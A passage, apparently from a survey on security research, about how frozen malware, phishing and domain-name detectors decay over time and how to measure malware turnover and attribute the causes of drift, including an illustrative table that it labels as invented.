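The PDF result is the least informative about decay, as Kan and colleagues partly acknowledge. Drebin's score barely changed for nine months before it fell, so a ten-week test would have made Android malware look stable too.

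Yang and colleagues tested four frozen Windows malware detectors month by month on their BODMAS dataset. Each detector was trained on an older dataset, with its threshold set to give false alarms on at most 0.1% of benign validation files. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector and training data | Validation | October 2019 | June 2020 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, SOREL (2017–2019) | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.957 |
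| Trees, EMBER (2017–2018) | 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.978 | 0.921 |
| Neural network, SOREL (2017–2019) | 0.980 | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.829 |
| Trees, UCSB (mostly 2017–2018) | 0.921 | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.560 |

All four detectors performed worst in August and September 2020, but in a study that ended in June they would have appeared to improve with age. F1 also understates the neural network's decline. The network's precision was close to 1 in both October and the following September, so recall can be calculated from F1. Between those months, the share of malware it missed rose from about 10% to 29%.

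Part of the UCSB detector's drop between validation and October comes from a difference in the data rather than decay. Its training data consists mainly of packed programs, which their makers have compressed or disguised, while BODMAS has a more ordinary mix. A fair curve starts with a test slot from the same source as the later ones.

False alarms also rose, but only briefly. In February 2020 the two SOREL detectors flagged 4.8% and 6.7% of benign files, and by March the rates were back down to 0.13% and 0.35%. Yang and colleagues interpret such spikes as a sign of drift in benign software.

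The choice of measure can hide drift on Windows. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a LightGBM detector on the first three months of BODMAS and found a ROC-AUC of at least 0.9986 in every later month. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one, so it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold still works. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, about six times the intended rate. Malware from families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the detector caught 70–96% of it, compared with 97–99% for known families.

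A better comparison between file types would use the same labelling rule, base rate and time window for all of them. *EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset of more than 3.2 million files in six formats, could supply the data.

### Domain names generated by malware

The most detailed recent measurement of decay outside malware files concerns domain names. Some malware contacts its operators by generating thousands of domain names from a formula, and the operators register a few of them. Detectors try to recognise these names from their spelling. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained their own detector and ten others on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on each year from 2020 to 2025. The table shows four of these detectors. Endgame and MIT are neural networks from 2016, DRIFT is the team's own detector, and the last is a general language model that the team trained further for this task.

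| Detector | False positive rate, 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Malicious names missed, 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame | 3.8% | 4.7% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| MIT | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| DRIFT | 3.3% | 4.0% | 9.7% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 19.2% | 19.3% |

Here false alarms grew faster than misses, so the rule of thumb from Android, that ageing detectors miss attacks but raise few false alarms, would not hold for this task. Legitimate domain names change quickly as companies and fashions change, and about a third of the entries on a list of popular sites are replaced within a year.

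The language model decays the least of the four detectors, and only slightly, but it makes by far the most errors. Any of the other three would be a better choice even after six years.

Most of the rise in false alarms came between 2023 and 2024, when Endgame's rate went from 4.7% to 10.9%. Some of this apparent drift may come from changes in the data sources. One of the two lists of legitimate sites closed in 2022, and the number of benign names collected per year fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024. The number of malware families in the collection also rose from 81 to 148 in 2024. But new families were also harder to detect, with DRIFT missing 14.4% of names from families it had never seen, compared with 5.2% of all malicious names.

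### Phishing

Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, tested detectors that flag web addresses used in phishing, where attackers steal personal information through fake messages and sites. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on about 10,000 addresses from 2016. In cross-validation on the 2016 data, it detected 86.3% of phishing addresses. It detected 56.2% of those from 2019, 65.9% from 2021 and 56.9% from 2024, while false positives rose from 10.8% to between 19% and 33%.

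Almost all of that loss had appeared by the first later test, and the next five years added nothing to it. One would expect a sudden drop followed by a plateau if the datasets differ for reasons other than age, and these came from different repositories. Tests within a single collection support this explanation. On three other datasets, each covering one to three years, Fernando and Komninos trained on the earlier addresses and tested on the later ones, and the random forest detected between 93.9% and 96.5%. Those periods are too short to rule out slow decay over eight years.

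The age of the training data seems to matter somewhat. Detectors trained on data from 2019 and 2021 caught 68.1% and 68.9% of the phishing addresses from 2024, about 12 points more than the one trained on 2016 data. It is unclear how much of the original 29-point drop is due to age.

*PhishingHook* (2025) studies a newer form of phishing in which criminals publish fraudulent programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal cryptocurrency. Three detectors trained on programs from October 2023 to January 2024 declined only slightly over the next nine months, with AUTs for F1 of 0.79, 0.84 and 0.89. As with Drebin, stability over the first nine months is weak evidence about the second year.

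### Fraud, spam and network intrusion

Few public measurements exist for the remaining kinds of attack. For fraud, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports on a frozen Isolation Forest, which flags unusual transactions without learning from fraud labels. Its F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive test windows. The steepest fall came between the second and third windows, when the share of fraudulent transactions also dropped, from 3.49% to 3.13%. That drop explains little of the decline, since it would lower F1 only to about 0.26 if precision and recall both started at 0.27. Still, a detector with a starting F1 of 0.27 is weak evidence of how a bank's working system would get worse over time.

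*Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) found hardly any decay in a related task, picking out cases that expert inspectors consider anomalous. A model trained once on 10,000 cases averaged an F1 of 0.87 over five later blocks of 2,500 cases, the same as models retrained before each block. Its scores fell slightly in the last two blocks. The labels are risk assessments, not confirmed frauds. Time is measured in cases instead of months, so the result gives no yearly rate of decay.

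Spam was the original example of this arms race, but there seem to be no recent public decay curves for frozen email filters. Most research on changing spam studies filters that detect drift and update themselves. *Online detection and infographic explanation of spam reviews with data drift adaptation* (2024) reviews earlier work of this kind on tweets, Yelp reviews and email. Such studies can show that updating helps, but they don't measure how fast an unchanged filter would fail. Email providers have the dated messages and user reports needed to measure this, and could run an old filter in the background without letting it block anything.

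For network intrusion, researchers mostly lack suitable data. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, and a single snapshot can't show drift however evaluators split it. *IDSForge* (2026), for example, tests "long-term detection" of network attacks on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset that covers five days, the first of which contains no attacks. The researchers also update the detector after each day, so the test can't produce a decay curve for a frozen one. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), a review of the field, found that studies still mainly report ordinary accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and recommends measures that track performance from one time window to the next. Until researchers collect labelled traffic over months or years, public data can't show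 whether intrusion detectors age more like Drebin or the Windows detectors.

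## Measuring how fast malware changes by using old models

An evaluator can use a frozen detector to measure how fast malware changes, as well as plotting a decay curve to measure the detector itself. If the detector can flag files unlike those in its training data, the share of such files in each later month estimates the malware's turnover. The later files need dates but no labels.

### Sixteen models, one for each month

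Harang and Ducau ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They collected 3 million Windows programs for each month from January 2017 to April 2018, about 48 million in all, from a service that gathers files for security research. They assigned each file to the month the service first received it. About 70% of the files were benign.

They trained one neural network on each month's files, always with the same settings, and ran it on the files from every later month. The January 2017 network scored files from 15 later months, the February network from 14, and so on, which gives 120 pairs of a network and a later month. For each pair, they counted how many files the network scored with high confidence and how many with low confidence.

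### Where the confidence score comes from

An ordinary neural network suits this purpose poorly because it makes confident predictions even on inputs far from its training data. A network trained on cats and dogs will label a whale as one or the other. *Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) proposed a remedy and tested it on images. It gives each class several outputs instead of one and makes all the outputs sum to 1. With ω outputs per class, training pushes each output of the correct class towards 1/ω and all the others towards 0. This makes the outputs of a class agree near the training samples but does not force them to agree elsewhere.

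The score for a class k multiplies its outputs o together:

s_k = ω^ω × o₁ × o₂ × … × o_ω

The product is largest when the outputs are equal, so disagreement lowers the score. Harang and Ducau define a model's confidence in a file as the malicious score plus the benign score. With two outputs per class, three files might come out like this:

| File | Malicious outputs | Benign outputs | Confidence |
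|---|---|---|---|
| Close to known malware | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Unlike the training files | 0.90, 0.10 | 0, 0 | 0.36 |
| Halfway between the classes | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |

A model may have low confidence in its classification of a file either because the file is unlike anything in its training data or because it lies near the boundary between malicious and benign.

Harang and Ducau counted a confidence of 0.1 or less as low and 0.9 or more as high. Under these limits, a file can count as low-confidence even when the model leans heavily towards "malicious". With 16 outputs per class, a file whose malicious outputs add up to 0.86, split evenly, has a confidence of 0.86¹⁶, or about 0.09. With 10 outputs, the same file would have a confidence of 0.22 and fall in the middle group. Harang and Ducau give the number of outputs as 16 in their main text and 10 in their appendix,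 so anyone repeating the experiment should try both.

### Turnover and retirement

As the models aged, the share of low-confidence files rose and the share of high-confidence files fell. The monthly figures were noisy, so Harang and Ducau fitted a straight line to each of these two shares. The two lines also determine the trend for the middle group, because the three shares must add up to 100%.

| Confidence | Change per month | Change per quarter |
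|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1 or less) | +0.34 points | +1.0 points |
| Middle | +1.00 points | +3.0 points |
| High (0.9 or more) | −1.34 points | −4.0 points |

Harang and Ducau said to expect about 1% of established samples to be replaced each quarter by samples that look new to the model, and about 4% of the most recognisable samples to be retired. They concluded that malware changes slowly and that attackers retire old malware more often than they invent new kinds.

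They also warned of "large error bars", without giving a numerical range, and said that the rates would vary by model and dataset. The 120 points are also less informative than 120 independent points would be, because up to 15 models scored the same month's files and an unusual month affects all of that month's points.

The gap between the two rates depends partly on the groups' limits. With a single limit at 0.5, any share lost by the upper group would go to the lower one, so the two rates would be equal. The 4% and the 1% differ because three quarters of the share lost by the high-confidence group went to the middle group, whose files are neither clearly familiar nor clearly new. Some of those files may be new versions of old malware, which would count as modest innovation.

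The percentages also refer to all files, most of which were benign. Harang and Ducau interpreted the 1% as new malware, but they did not report malicious and benign files separately. If both classes changed equally fast, 1% is right for malware too. If all the additional low-confidence files were malicious, they would make up about 3.4% of malware per quarter, and if all were benign, malware turnover would be zero. By the same calculation, the loss of high-confidence files could be as high as 13% of malware per quarter, which would no longer be slow.

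Old malware can also look new to a model. Each model learned from a single month of data, so a family that was active in 2016, absent in January 2017 and active again in March would look new to the January model. A model trained on a full year would recognise more of these returning families and give a lower estimate of turnover.

In their first announcement, Harang and Ducau promised another measure, based on Fisher information, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Their white paper has almost the same abstract, but it refers to "model confidence measures" instead. Neither the paper nor the slides contain a result based on Fisher information, and the published rates use only the confidence score. In both, Harang and Ducau promise to release the code later.

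### Newer estimates

The Sophos rates are for Windows files from 2017 and early 2018, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer files. Later datasets allow a simpler estimate, the share of malware that belongs to families absent from the training data.

| Data | What counts as new | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harang and Ducau, 2017–2018 | Any file with low confidence | Share grows by 1 point per quarter |
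| BODMAS, 2019–2020 | Malware from families absent from the first three months | From 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware |
| *EMBER2024*, late 2024 | Malware from families absent from the previous 52 weeks | 0.9% over 12 weeks |

The EMBER2024 figure comes from 2,709 files in 75 new families, among about 303,000 malicious test files. Its closeness to the Sophos rate is probably a coincidence, because the Sophos rate is the growth of a share from quarter to quarter, while the EMBER2024 figure is the average share during the first quarter after training. The EMBER2024 figure also undercounts new families, because it leaves out those with fewer than ten test files, and about 16% of the dataset's malware has no family label.

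The BODMAS estimate, from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, is much higher. Its training period was a quarter as long, so it included fewer of the later families, and the test ran for most of a year. An evaluator who quotes a turnover rate should therefore also give the length of the training period and the age of the model.

On Android, the choice of dataset matters just as much. Chow and colleagues calculated the share of malware from 2015 to 2018 that belonged to families already present in 2014. New families steadily replaced the old ones in the Transcendent dataset, but there was no clear trend in APIGraph, which covers the same years. The date of sampling matters too. Chow and colleagues rebuilt two versions of Transcendent, and the one drawn from the 2025 archive shows lower turnover for 2017 and 2018 than the one drawn from the 2019 archive.

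Email providers and banks could use the method on messages and payments, but they would need to measure their own rates, because the Windows malware figures don't measure how fast spam or fraud changes.

### Two families in detail

Harang and Ducau also followed two malware families through the 16 months. WannaCry is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and it spread around the world in May 2017. HWorld is an older Windows family that was missing from their January data. The January model was trained on neither family, so its scores show how it rated malware from families that were new to it.

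| | WannaCry | HWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Files, January 2017 to April 2018 | 20,372 | 138,429 |
| Share with high confidence from the January model | 55.9% | 2.75% |
| Share of those that the model detected | 99.98% | 94.3% |
| Lowest high-confidence share once the family was in the training data | 70% | 84% |
| Low-confidence share once the family was in the training data | 9% falling to 0.2% | 1.3% falling to 0.0008% |

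A model trained four months before the WannaCry outbreak treated more than half of the WannaCry files as familiar. Harang and Ducau suggest that WannaCry shares features with earlier ransomware, which was common in the January data. A malware family that is new to analysts and the public can therefore still resemble the files a detector was trained on.

HWorld, by contrast, was an old family that looked unfamiliar. Harang and Ducau do not report how many of the remaining 97% of HWorld files the January model detected. A detector can still catch a file when its confidence is low, so we don't know how many HWorld files an old detector would miss.

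The models needed few examples to learn either family. One model trained on 1,365 WannaCry files and 12,583 HWorld files, less than a tenth of each family's total, gave high confidence to 97.65% of all WannaCry files and 99.96% of all HWorld files. (Harang and Ducau call it the September model, but the counts are those for August.) They take WannaCry's larger remaining share of low-confidence files as a sign that its variants changed more.

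### Finding new families by distance

Confidence alone can't separate an unfamiliar file from a borderline one. Harang and Ducau therefore added a second measure, the distance from each file to its nearest neighbour in the training data. Each file is a list of 1,024 numbers, which they treat as a point in space. The distance between files x and y is the usual straight-line one:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …)

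If the model classifies a file with low confidence, the file probably lies near the boundary between the classes when its distance is small and is probably new when its distance is large. If many new files lie close together, they may belong to one new family, and an analyst can inspect a few of them instead of thousands.

Harang and Ducau compared the July 2017 files with the January training data in this way and looked through the dense clusters. They found 7,236 files that Sophos products detect as Mal/VB-ZS, 6,426 detected as Troj/Inject-CMP and three smaller groups, about 15,600 files in all. Some came from families absent in January, while others were new clusters under existing catch-all names. Several more clusters were benign, so an analyst still has to decide which new clusters are harmful. Harang and Ducau describe the method as early work and looked only at selected clusters,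 so it is unclear how many new families it would miss. It is also slow, because comparing two months exhaustively takes nine trillion distance calculations.

### Change within a family

Turnover can come from new families or from changes in old ones. To separate the two, Harang and Ducau took the nine most common families present in every month and measured the distance from each later file to the closest January 2017 file in the same family. If a family were changing steadily, these distances would grow. They stayed almost constant in every family except perhaps Ramnit-A, a worm. Even for the most distant 1% of files, the distances rose only briefly, around July, and were back near their earlier level a month later.

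The choice of families makes this result more likely. A family would not have been present in all 16 months if attackers had abandoned it or if it had changed so much that it received a new name. Family membership also depended on Sophos's detection names, so a variant that Sophos failed to recognise would be missing from the count.

An older study, *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012), reached a similar result with different features. It examined more than 3,500 samples from three families, collected over more than five years and already unpacked by an antivirus company. The researchers counted pairs of consecutive processor instructions in each program and compared the counts with those of an early member of the same family. The similarity stayed in flat bands rather than falling over time as they had expected, as if each family contained a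 few versions that hardly changed.

The samples provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated programs would. In the Agent family, 1,548 of 1,902 samples have one of three creation times, all in December 2008. Singh and colleagues think that attackers had packed a few programs many times and that unpacking recovered near-copies. They also trained four kinds of classifier on older samples and again on newer ones. For three of them, accuracy at separating malware from benign files differed by less than half a percentage point. But all the benign files were Windows XP system libraries, which are so easy to tell from malware that the test was unlikely to reveal moderate drift.

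Their main point still holds despite these problems. Attackers can change a program's packing daily without changing the code inside. The input to a detector that reads the packed file then changes constantly, while the input to one that reads the unpacked instructions changes very little. In a companion study of six families, Singh and colleagues found the same flat bands and listed other possible causes, including separate subfamilies and traces that different packers leave in the code.

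The effect of feature type also appears on Android. *McNdroid* (2026) compared three feature types across the 20 largest families. Features recorded while an app runs stayed almost constant from year to year, while features based on graphs, which describe how the parts of an app connect, changed most. Most families were stable in all three. Haque and colleagues divided the samples of each of 100 Android families into ten groups by date and compared neighbouring groups. This makes families of very different sizes comparable, but the groups cover different lengths of time, so the results are not monthly rates.

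### Tracking families through learned rules

Two studies from 2026 measure how a malware family changes using the rules that a classifier learns about it. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) used the six largest Windows families in EMBER2024. They trained a small decision tree for each two-month window and turned it into if-then rules, such as "if the file imports this library and its entropy is above this value, it belongs to the family". Then they compared how heavily the rules of neighbouring windows relied on each feature. Unlike a confidence score, the rules let an analyst see what changed.

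Even though the researchers retrained the trees in every window, accuracy at telling a family from benign files fell to 60% in the middle of the year for one family, wacatac, while it stayed near 98% for four others. Changes in the rules predicted such falls poorly. One measure of these changes had a correlation of 0.8 with the next change in accuracy for wacatac but −0.85 for another family, cosmu. The method worked better when the trees had to tell two related families apart, with an average correlation of 0.42, but correlations for single families ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. If the windows span the dataset's 64 weeks, there are only about seven of them, so correlations of this size could easily be chance.

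Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, report a much better result, with their method correct in 92% of 480 trials. They measured the share of samples on which an old and a new set of rules disagree, and declared drift when it passed a threshold. But their "evolved" samples came from a program that alters malware until it evades a detector, and they kept only the successful alterations. The trials therefore show that the method detects large, deliberate changes, but not how fast real families change or whether it would detect a gradual shift.

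### How slow turnover can accompany fast decay

If only 1% of malware per quarter looks new, it seems odd that detectors can lose so much performance within a year or two. Part of the answer is that a good detector makes few mistakes to begin with, so a few new files can add a lot to the total. Suppose a share q of malware is new, and the detector misses a fraction m₁ of familiar malware and m₂ of new malware:

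share missed = (1 − q)m₁ + q m₂

Yang and colleagues reported miss rates for October 2019 of 3.4% for known malware families and 43% for new ones. At those rates, a detector would miss 5.0% of malware if 4% of it came from new families, which is the share a year of turnover at the Sophos rate would bring. That is almost half again as many misses as when all the malware comes from known families. If 18% came from new families, as in the BODMAS estimate, the detector would miss 10.5%, about three times the 3.4% baseline.

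Turnover of 4% can't explain the largest declines, because even a detector that missed every new file would lose at most 4 points of recall. The neural network that Yang and colleagues tested lost about 19 points in 11 months. Some of the difference may come from the datasets, but the rest has to come from malware that does not look new.

A detector can stop detecting a malware family that has hardly changed. Suppose it flags files that score above 0.50, and most members of a large family score 0.52. If a small change in how the attackers build the files lowers that score to 0.48, the detector misses nearly all of them, even though their distance to the training data has barely changed. Because malware is concentrated in a few large families, missing one can noticeably lower recall. In *EMBER2024*, 12 of 6,787 families account for 34% of the malicious files, or nearly 3% each on average.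 Missing one of these 12 would lower recall by about 3 points, even with no turnover.

Malware can also come to resemble benign software. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors on harmful packages from NPM, a public library of JavaScript code. One learned detector's performance collapsed between 2022 and 2023, even though its settings hadn't changed. The malware had become simpler and less disguised, and it did so little that it was statistically indistinguishable from harmless packages in the features the detector used. The detector partly recovered in 2024 and 2025, when more attackers began to misuse scripts that run during installation, which was one of those features. A count of unfamiliar files could easily have missed the collapse, because the malicious packages had come to resemble familiar files.

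### Confident mistakes

A model can be confidently wrong about a new sample. For example, the January model classified about 3,800 HWorld files with high confidence but failed to detect 5.7% of them, so it labeled roughly 220 malicious files as benign. A search for low-confidence files would have found none of these.

Benign files cause the same problem. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on benign programs built with a set of developer tools missing from its training data. MalConv gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999. It had learned to recognise the tools instead of the malware. A decision-tree model that used features of the file's structure still separated the same programs from malware almost perfectly.

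Confidence scores tend to be least reliable when the data has changed, which is when an evaluator most needs them. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) examined how detectors trained on unpacked programs handled packed ones. Filters based on the model's predicted probabilities tended to let through more wrong answers than the alternatives it tested. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, argue that evaluators should check at each point in time whether confidence still matches accuracy. Otherwise, analysts may label files that do little to improve the detector. This check needs some labels, so a confidence score saves less labelling than it first appears to.

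Confident mistakes also weaken one conclusion of the Sophos study. Harang and Ducau took the low rate of novelty and the stability of families as signs that few attackers were trying to evade machine learning. That may well have been true in 2018. But if an attacker makes malware resemble benign software, the files look familiar, and the confidence score would count them as unchanged.

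## Working out what caused the decay

A detector's performance can decay because attackers changed their files to evade it, because they changed them for some other reason, or because benign files changed. A decay curve doesn't distinguish between these causes. To find the cause, an evaluator has to work out which samples the detector misses, then what changed in those samples, then whether attackers made the change in response to the detector. In one collection of Android apps, researchers have traced most of the decline to two malware families and a handful of features, but it is much harder to establish that attackers make such changes in response to detectors.

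### Comparing an old model with one from the test month

In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan and colleagues compared an old model with models also trained on some apps from the test month. They used the Transcendent dataset of Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and a linear classifier with Drebin's features. For each test month, they set aside half of the apps for testing and used the other half as extra training data.

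| Model | Training data |
|---|---|
| Base model | First six months of 2014 |
| Malware-only oracle | The same, plus malicious apps from half of the test month |
| Full oracle | The same, plus malicious and benign apps from half of the test month |

An oracle here is a model with information that no defender would have had in time. Suppose that in some month the base model has an F1 of 0.40. The malware-only oracle, which adds that month's malware, has an F1 of 0.83, and the full oracle, which also adds that month's benign apps, has 0.85. The malware accounts for 0.43 of the 0.45 recovered, so nearly all of the loss comes from changes in malware.

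In the real data, the two oracles scored almost the same, so changes in benign apps explain little of the decline. This fits the low false positive rates that Haque and colleagues found for ageing Android detectors. The result may not hold for other tasks. Detectors of domain names generated by malware lost more performance to false alarms than to misses, so the same comparison would probably show that benign names caused much of the loss.

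Chow and colleagues then looked for the months in which the base model suddenly fell behind. For each month t, they calculated the gap

d(t) = F1 of the full oracle − F1 of the base model

and picked the three months with the largest increase, d(t) − d(t − 1), among those where the oracle was ahead. These were months 25, 31 and 52 of the test, or July 2016, January 2017 and October 2018 if month 1 is July 2014. The last two dates match the falls in Drebin's decay curve in early 2017 and late 2018.

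To find the families responsible, the team counted how many more samples of each family the oracle detected than the base model did, and divided by the number of samples that month. Airpush stood out in month 25, and both Airpush and Dnotua stood out in months 31 and 52. As a check, the team added Dnotua samples from months 31 to 36 to the original training data. The detector's scores over the whole test period improved greatly, although some drops remained. The improvement is most convincing after month 36, because the added samples came from earlier months.

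### A new family and a changed one

The Airpush and Dnotua families contributed to the decay in different ways. For each of the five largest families, Chow and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the early samples and tested it on the later ones.

| Family | Period of training samples | Later samples detected |
|---|---|---|
| Revmob | First half of 2014 | 100% |
| Dnotua | Its first months in the data, from month 31 | 98.7% |
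| Dowgin | First half of 2014 | 84.0% |
| Airpush | First half of 2014 | 51.4% |
| Kuguo | First half of 2014 | 36.8% |

Dnotua was absent from the base model's training data, but it hardly changed after it appeared, so a classifier trained on it could still detect it later. Airpush was in the training data from the start and changed later. Kuguo has the lowest figure, but it did little harm to the base model's performance because it closely resembles Dowgin. A classifier trained only on Dowgin detected 93.7% of the later Kuguo samples.

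The team also compared how much weight the base model and the oracle gave to each feature of the missed apps. For Dnotua, only three features had any weight. The average weight of the web address googletagmanager.com was 0.7 in the base model and 41.7 in the oracle, and that of a command that starts a background service was 0.6 and 34.0. Neither feature is harmful in itself. The address belongs to a common tool for tracking and advertising, and it appears in 88.6% of Dnotua samples but also in 39.2% of benign apps. The command is more distinctive, appearing in 88.0% of Dnotua samples and 6.1% of benign apps.

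For Airpush, the weight of the address market.android.com changed the most, rising from about 1 to 86. This address appears in 51.5% of Airpush samples and 0.7% of benign apps.

Neither family is a clear case of criminals evading a detector. Airpush is an advertising library that app developers build into their products. Some malicious apps misuse it, but many antivirus engines also flag apps merely for containing an old version, because its notification ads break Google's guidelines. A change in the web addresses it contacts could come from an ordinary software update. Dnotua is usually classed as riskware, software that may create a security risk but isn't plainly malicious.

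The finding also depends on which families were included. The team analysed only the five largest of the dataset's 177, so it could not have found a decline spread over many small ones. This is less worrying because the decay curve for the reduced dataset looked similar to the one for all families, and because the team ran the check with added Dnotua samples on the full dataset. But the exact months remain uncertain, because Transcendent uses the unreliable dex dates.

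An evaluator can use this method on spam or fraud if the samples are labeled by campaign or group. It can't serve as a live alarm, because the oracles need correct labels from the month under test.

### New features, or new uses of old ones

The base model's feature list already included googletagmanager.com and the command that starts a service, but the model gave them little weight. A detector can also fail because malware starts using something that isn't on the list, such as a new encryption library. *Is It Overkill?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much each kind of change matters, calling a change in the use of existing features "data-space drift" and the arrival of new features "feature-space drift".

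They used about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021, with 10% malware in each month, and compared three versions of a neural network:

- one trained on the first three months of 2015 and never updated
- one retrained every month on the previous three months, always with the 20,000 features selected in early 2015
- one retrained on the same schedule, with a fresh selection of 20,000 features each time

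The frozen version decayed. Both retrained versions kept high scores, which were almost identical up to the end of 2021. In the later years, the version with the 2015 features did slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the newly selected features were useful only for a short time. They repeated the test with a half and a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 and 50,000 features, and with two other kinds of model. None of these changes made a noticeable difference between the scores of the two retrained versions.

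Apps had kept acquiring new features, so a lack of them doesn't explain this. The number of distinct features seen in the data grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021. In a three-month window that ended in November 2021, the monthly selection had replaced 19,356 of the 20,000 original features, and only about 2,100 of the originals still occurred in any app. A retrained model that kept its 2015 list therefore did as well as a model with a current list, even though only about a tenth of the features on the 2015 list were still in use.

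One possible explanation is that the new features mostly duplicate the old ones. For instance, an app that contacts a new advertising server may also use an old permission. Chen and colleagues reject this because the average correlation between new features and the features they replaced was only 0.0024. That figure can't rule out duplication, since it averages over every pair of a new feature and one of 1,495 replaced features. If each new feature were a perfect copy of one replaced feature and unrelated to the rest, the average would be even lower, at 1/1,495, or about 0.0007.

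The result was the same for Windows programs from 2017 and 2018 in the EMBER dataset. The number of distinct text features, such as the names of imported functions, rose from 4.4 million to 20.7 million. The version with fixed features still had an F1 of 0.93 in the last month. This detector converts the text features into a fixed-length list of numbers, which probably keeps much of the turnover from reaching the model.

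New features did help in one setting. Chen and colleagues also tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself with each new app and can use its own predictions as labels. Its F1 stayed above 0.8 with correct labels, whether or not it added new features. When it used its own labels, which were often wrong, its F1 was only about 0.6 to 0.7, and adding new features raised it. The test covered only 2015 and 2016.

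In Chen and colleagues' test, relearning the old features was enough to restore performance, so most of the loss came from changes in how malicious and benign apps used features that the detector could already measure. This won't be true of every attack, as image spam showed. The test also doesn't show why apps used these features differently. A criminal avoiding a detector and a developer updating an advertising library can both cause this change.

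### Testing against past, present and future opponents

Sethi and Kantardzic point out that adversarial drift depends on the deployed detector. Evidence for it therefore has to link the attackers' changes to that detector. Biologists who study hosts and parasites have a similar problem. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that when each side keeps adapting to the other, the infection rate among hosts and parasites of the same period may hardly change. Researchers address this with time-shift experiments, in which they take one side from a single point in time and test it against the other side from the past, present and future.

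*Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment on water fleas and a bacterium that infects them. Both leave dormant stages in the mud at the bottom of ponds. The researchers took cores from a pond in Belgium and cut them into layers 2 centimetres thick, each covering about two to four years. They hatched flea eggs and revived bacteria from the layers, then exposed the fleas from each layer to bacteria from the same layer, the layer below and the layer above.

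| Bacteria compared with the fleas | Average share of fleas infected |
|---|---|
| Older | 0.55 |
| Same period | 0.65 |
| Newer | 0.57 |

Bacteria from the fleas' own period infected more of them than older bacteria did in 10 of 13 comparisons, and more than newer bacteria did in 11 of 13. The bacteria had adapted to the fleas around them and then lost that advantage as the fleas changed. The evidence is moderate (p = 0.05 for the overall effect). It was stronger in the experiment that used three strains of bacteria from each layer, while the experiment that used a single strain showed no general pattern.

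As the Red Queen metaphor would suggest, the infection rate among pairs of fleas and bacteria from the same layer showed no trend over the decades. But newer bacteria produced more spores and reduced the fleas' fertility more. A company that tracked only its current detection rate could miss a similar rise in the damage per successful attack.

The shape of the results can also show what kind of race is under way. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two kinds. In an arms race in the narrow sense, both sides accumulate improvements, so newer parasites do better against any given host. In fluctuating selection, common types become rare and later return, so a parasite's success rises and falls with the time shift. Laboratory bacteria and the viruses that infect them showed the steady rise, while the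 water fleas fit the fluctuating pattern. Both kinds of race can produce a rising line over short periods, so a long series is needed to distinguish them.

The width of the time slots matters too. In a simple model of regular cycles, Gandon and colleagues derive the average infection rate as

W = 1/2 + A A′ cos(C − BD) × [sin(BG/2) / (BG/2)]²

Here A and A′ are the sizes of the swings in the host and the parasite, B sets the speed of the cycle, C is the parasite's lag behind the host, D is the time shift, and G is the length of time pooled into one sample. The square of the factor in brackets is close to 1 when G is very short and about 0.41 when a sample pools half a cycle. It is 0 when a sample pools a full cycle, so the pattern disappears. An evaluator who groups attacks by year would also miss tricks that come and go within a year.

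### A time-shift table for detectors

To run the same test on detectors, an evaluator needs archived copies of detectors from several years and attacks from the same years. *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race* arranges bacteria and viruses from days 1, 4 and 9 of an experiment in a grid. The next table is a similar grid for detectors and attacks, and all its numbers are invented. Each cell gives the share of attacks a detector catches, measured on samples it did not train on.

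| Detector's last year of training data | Attacks from 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 95% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| 2022 | 96% | 95% | 81% | 71% |
| 2023 | 97% | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| 2024 | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% |

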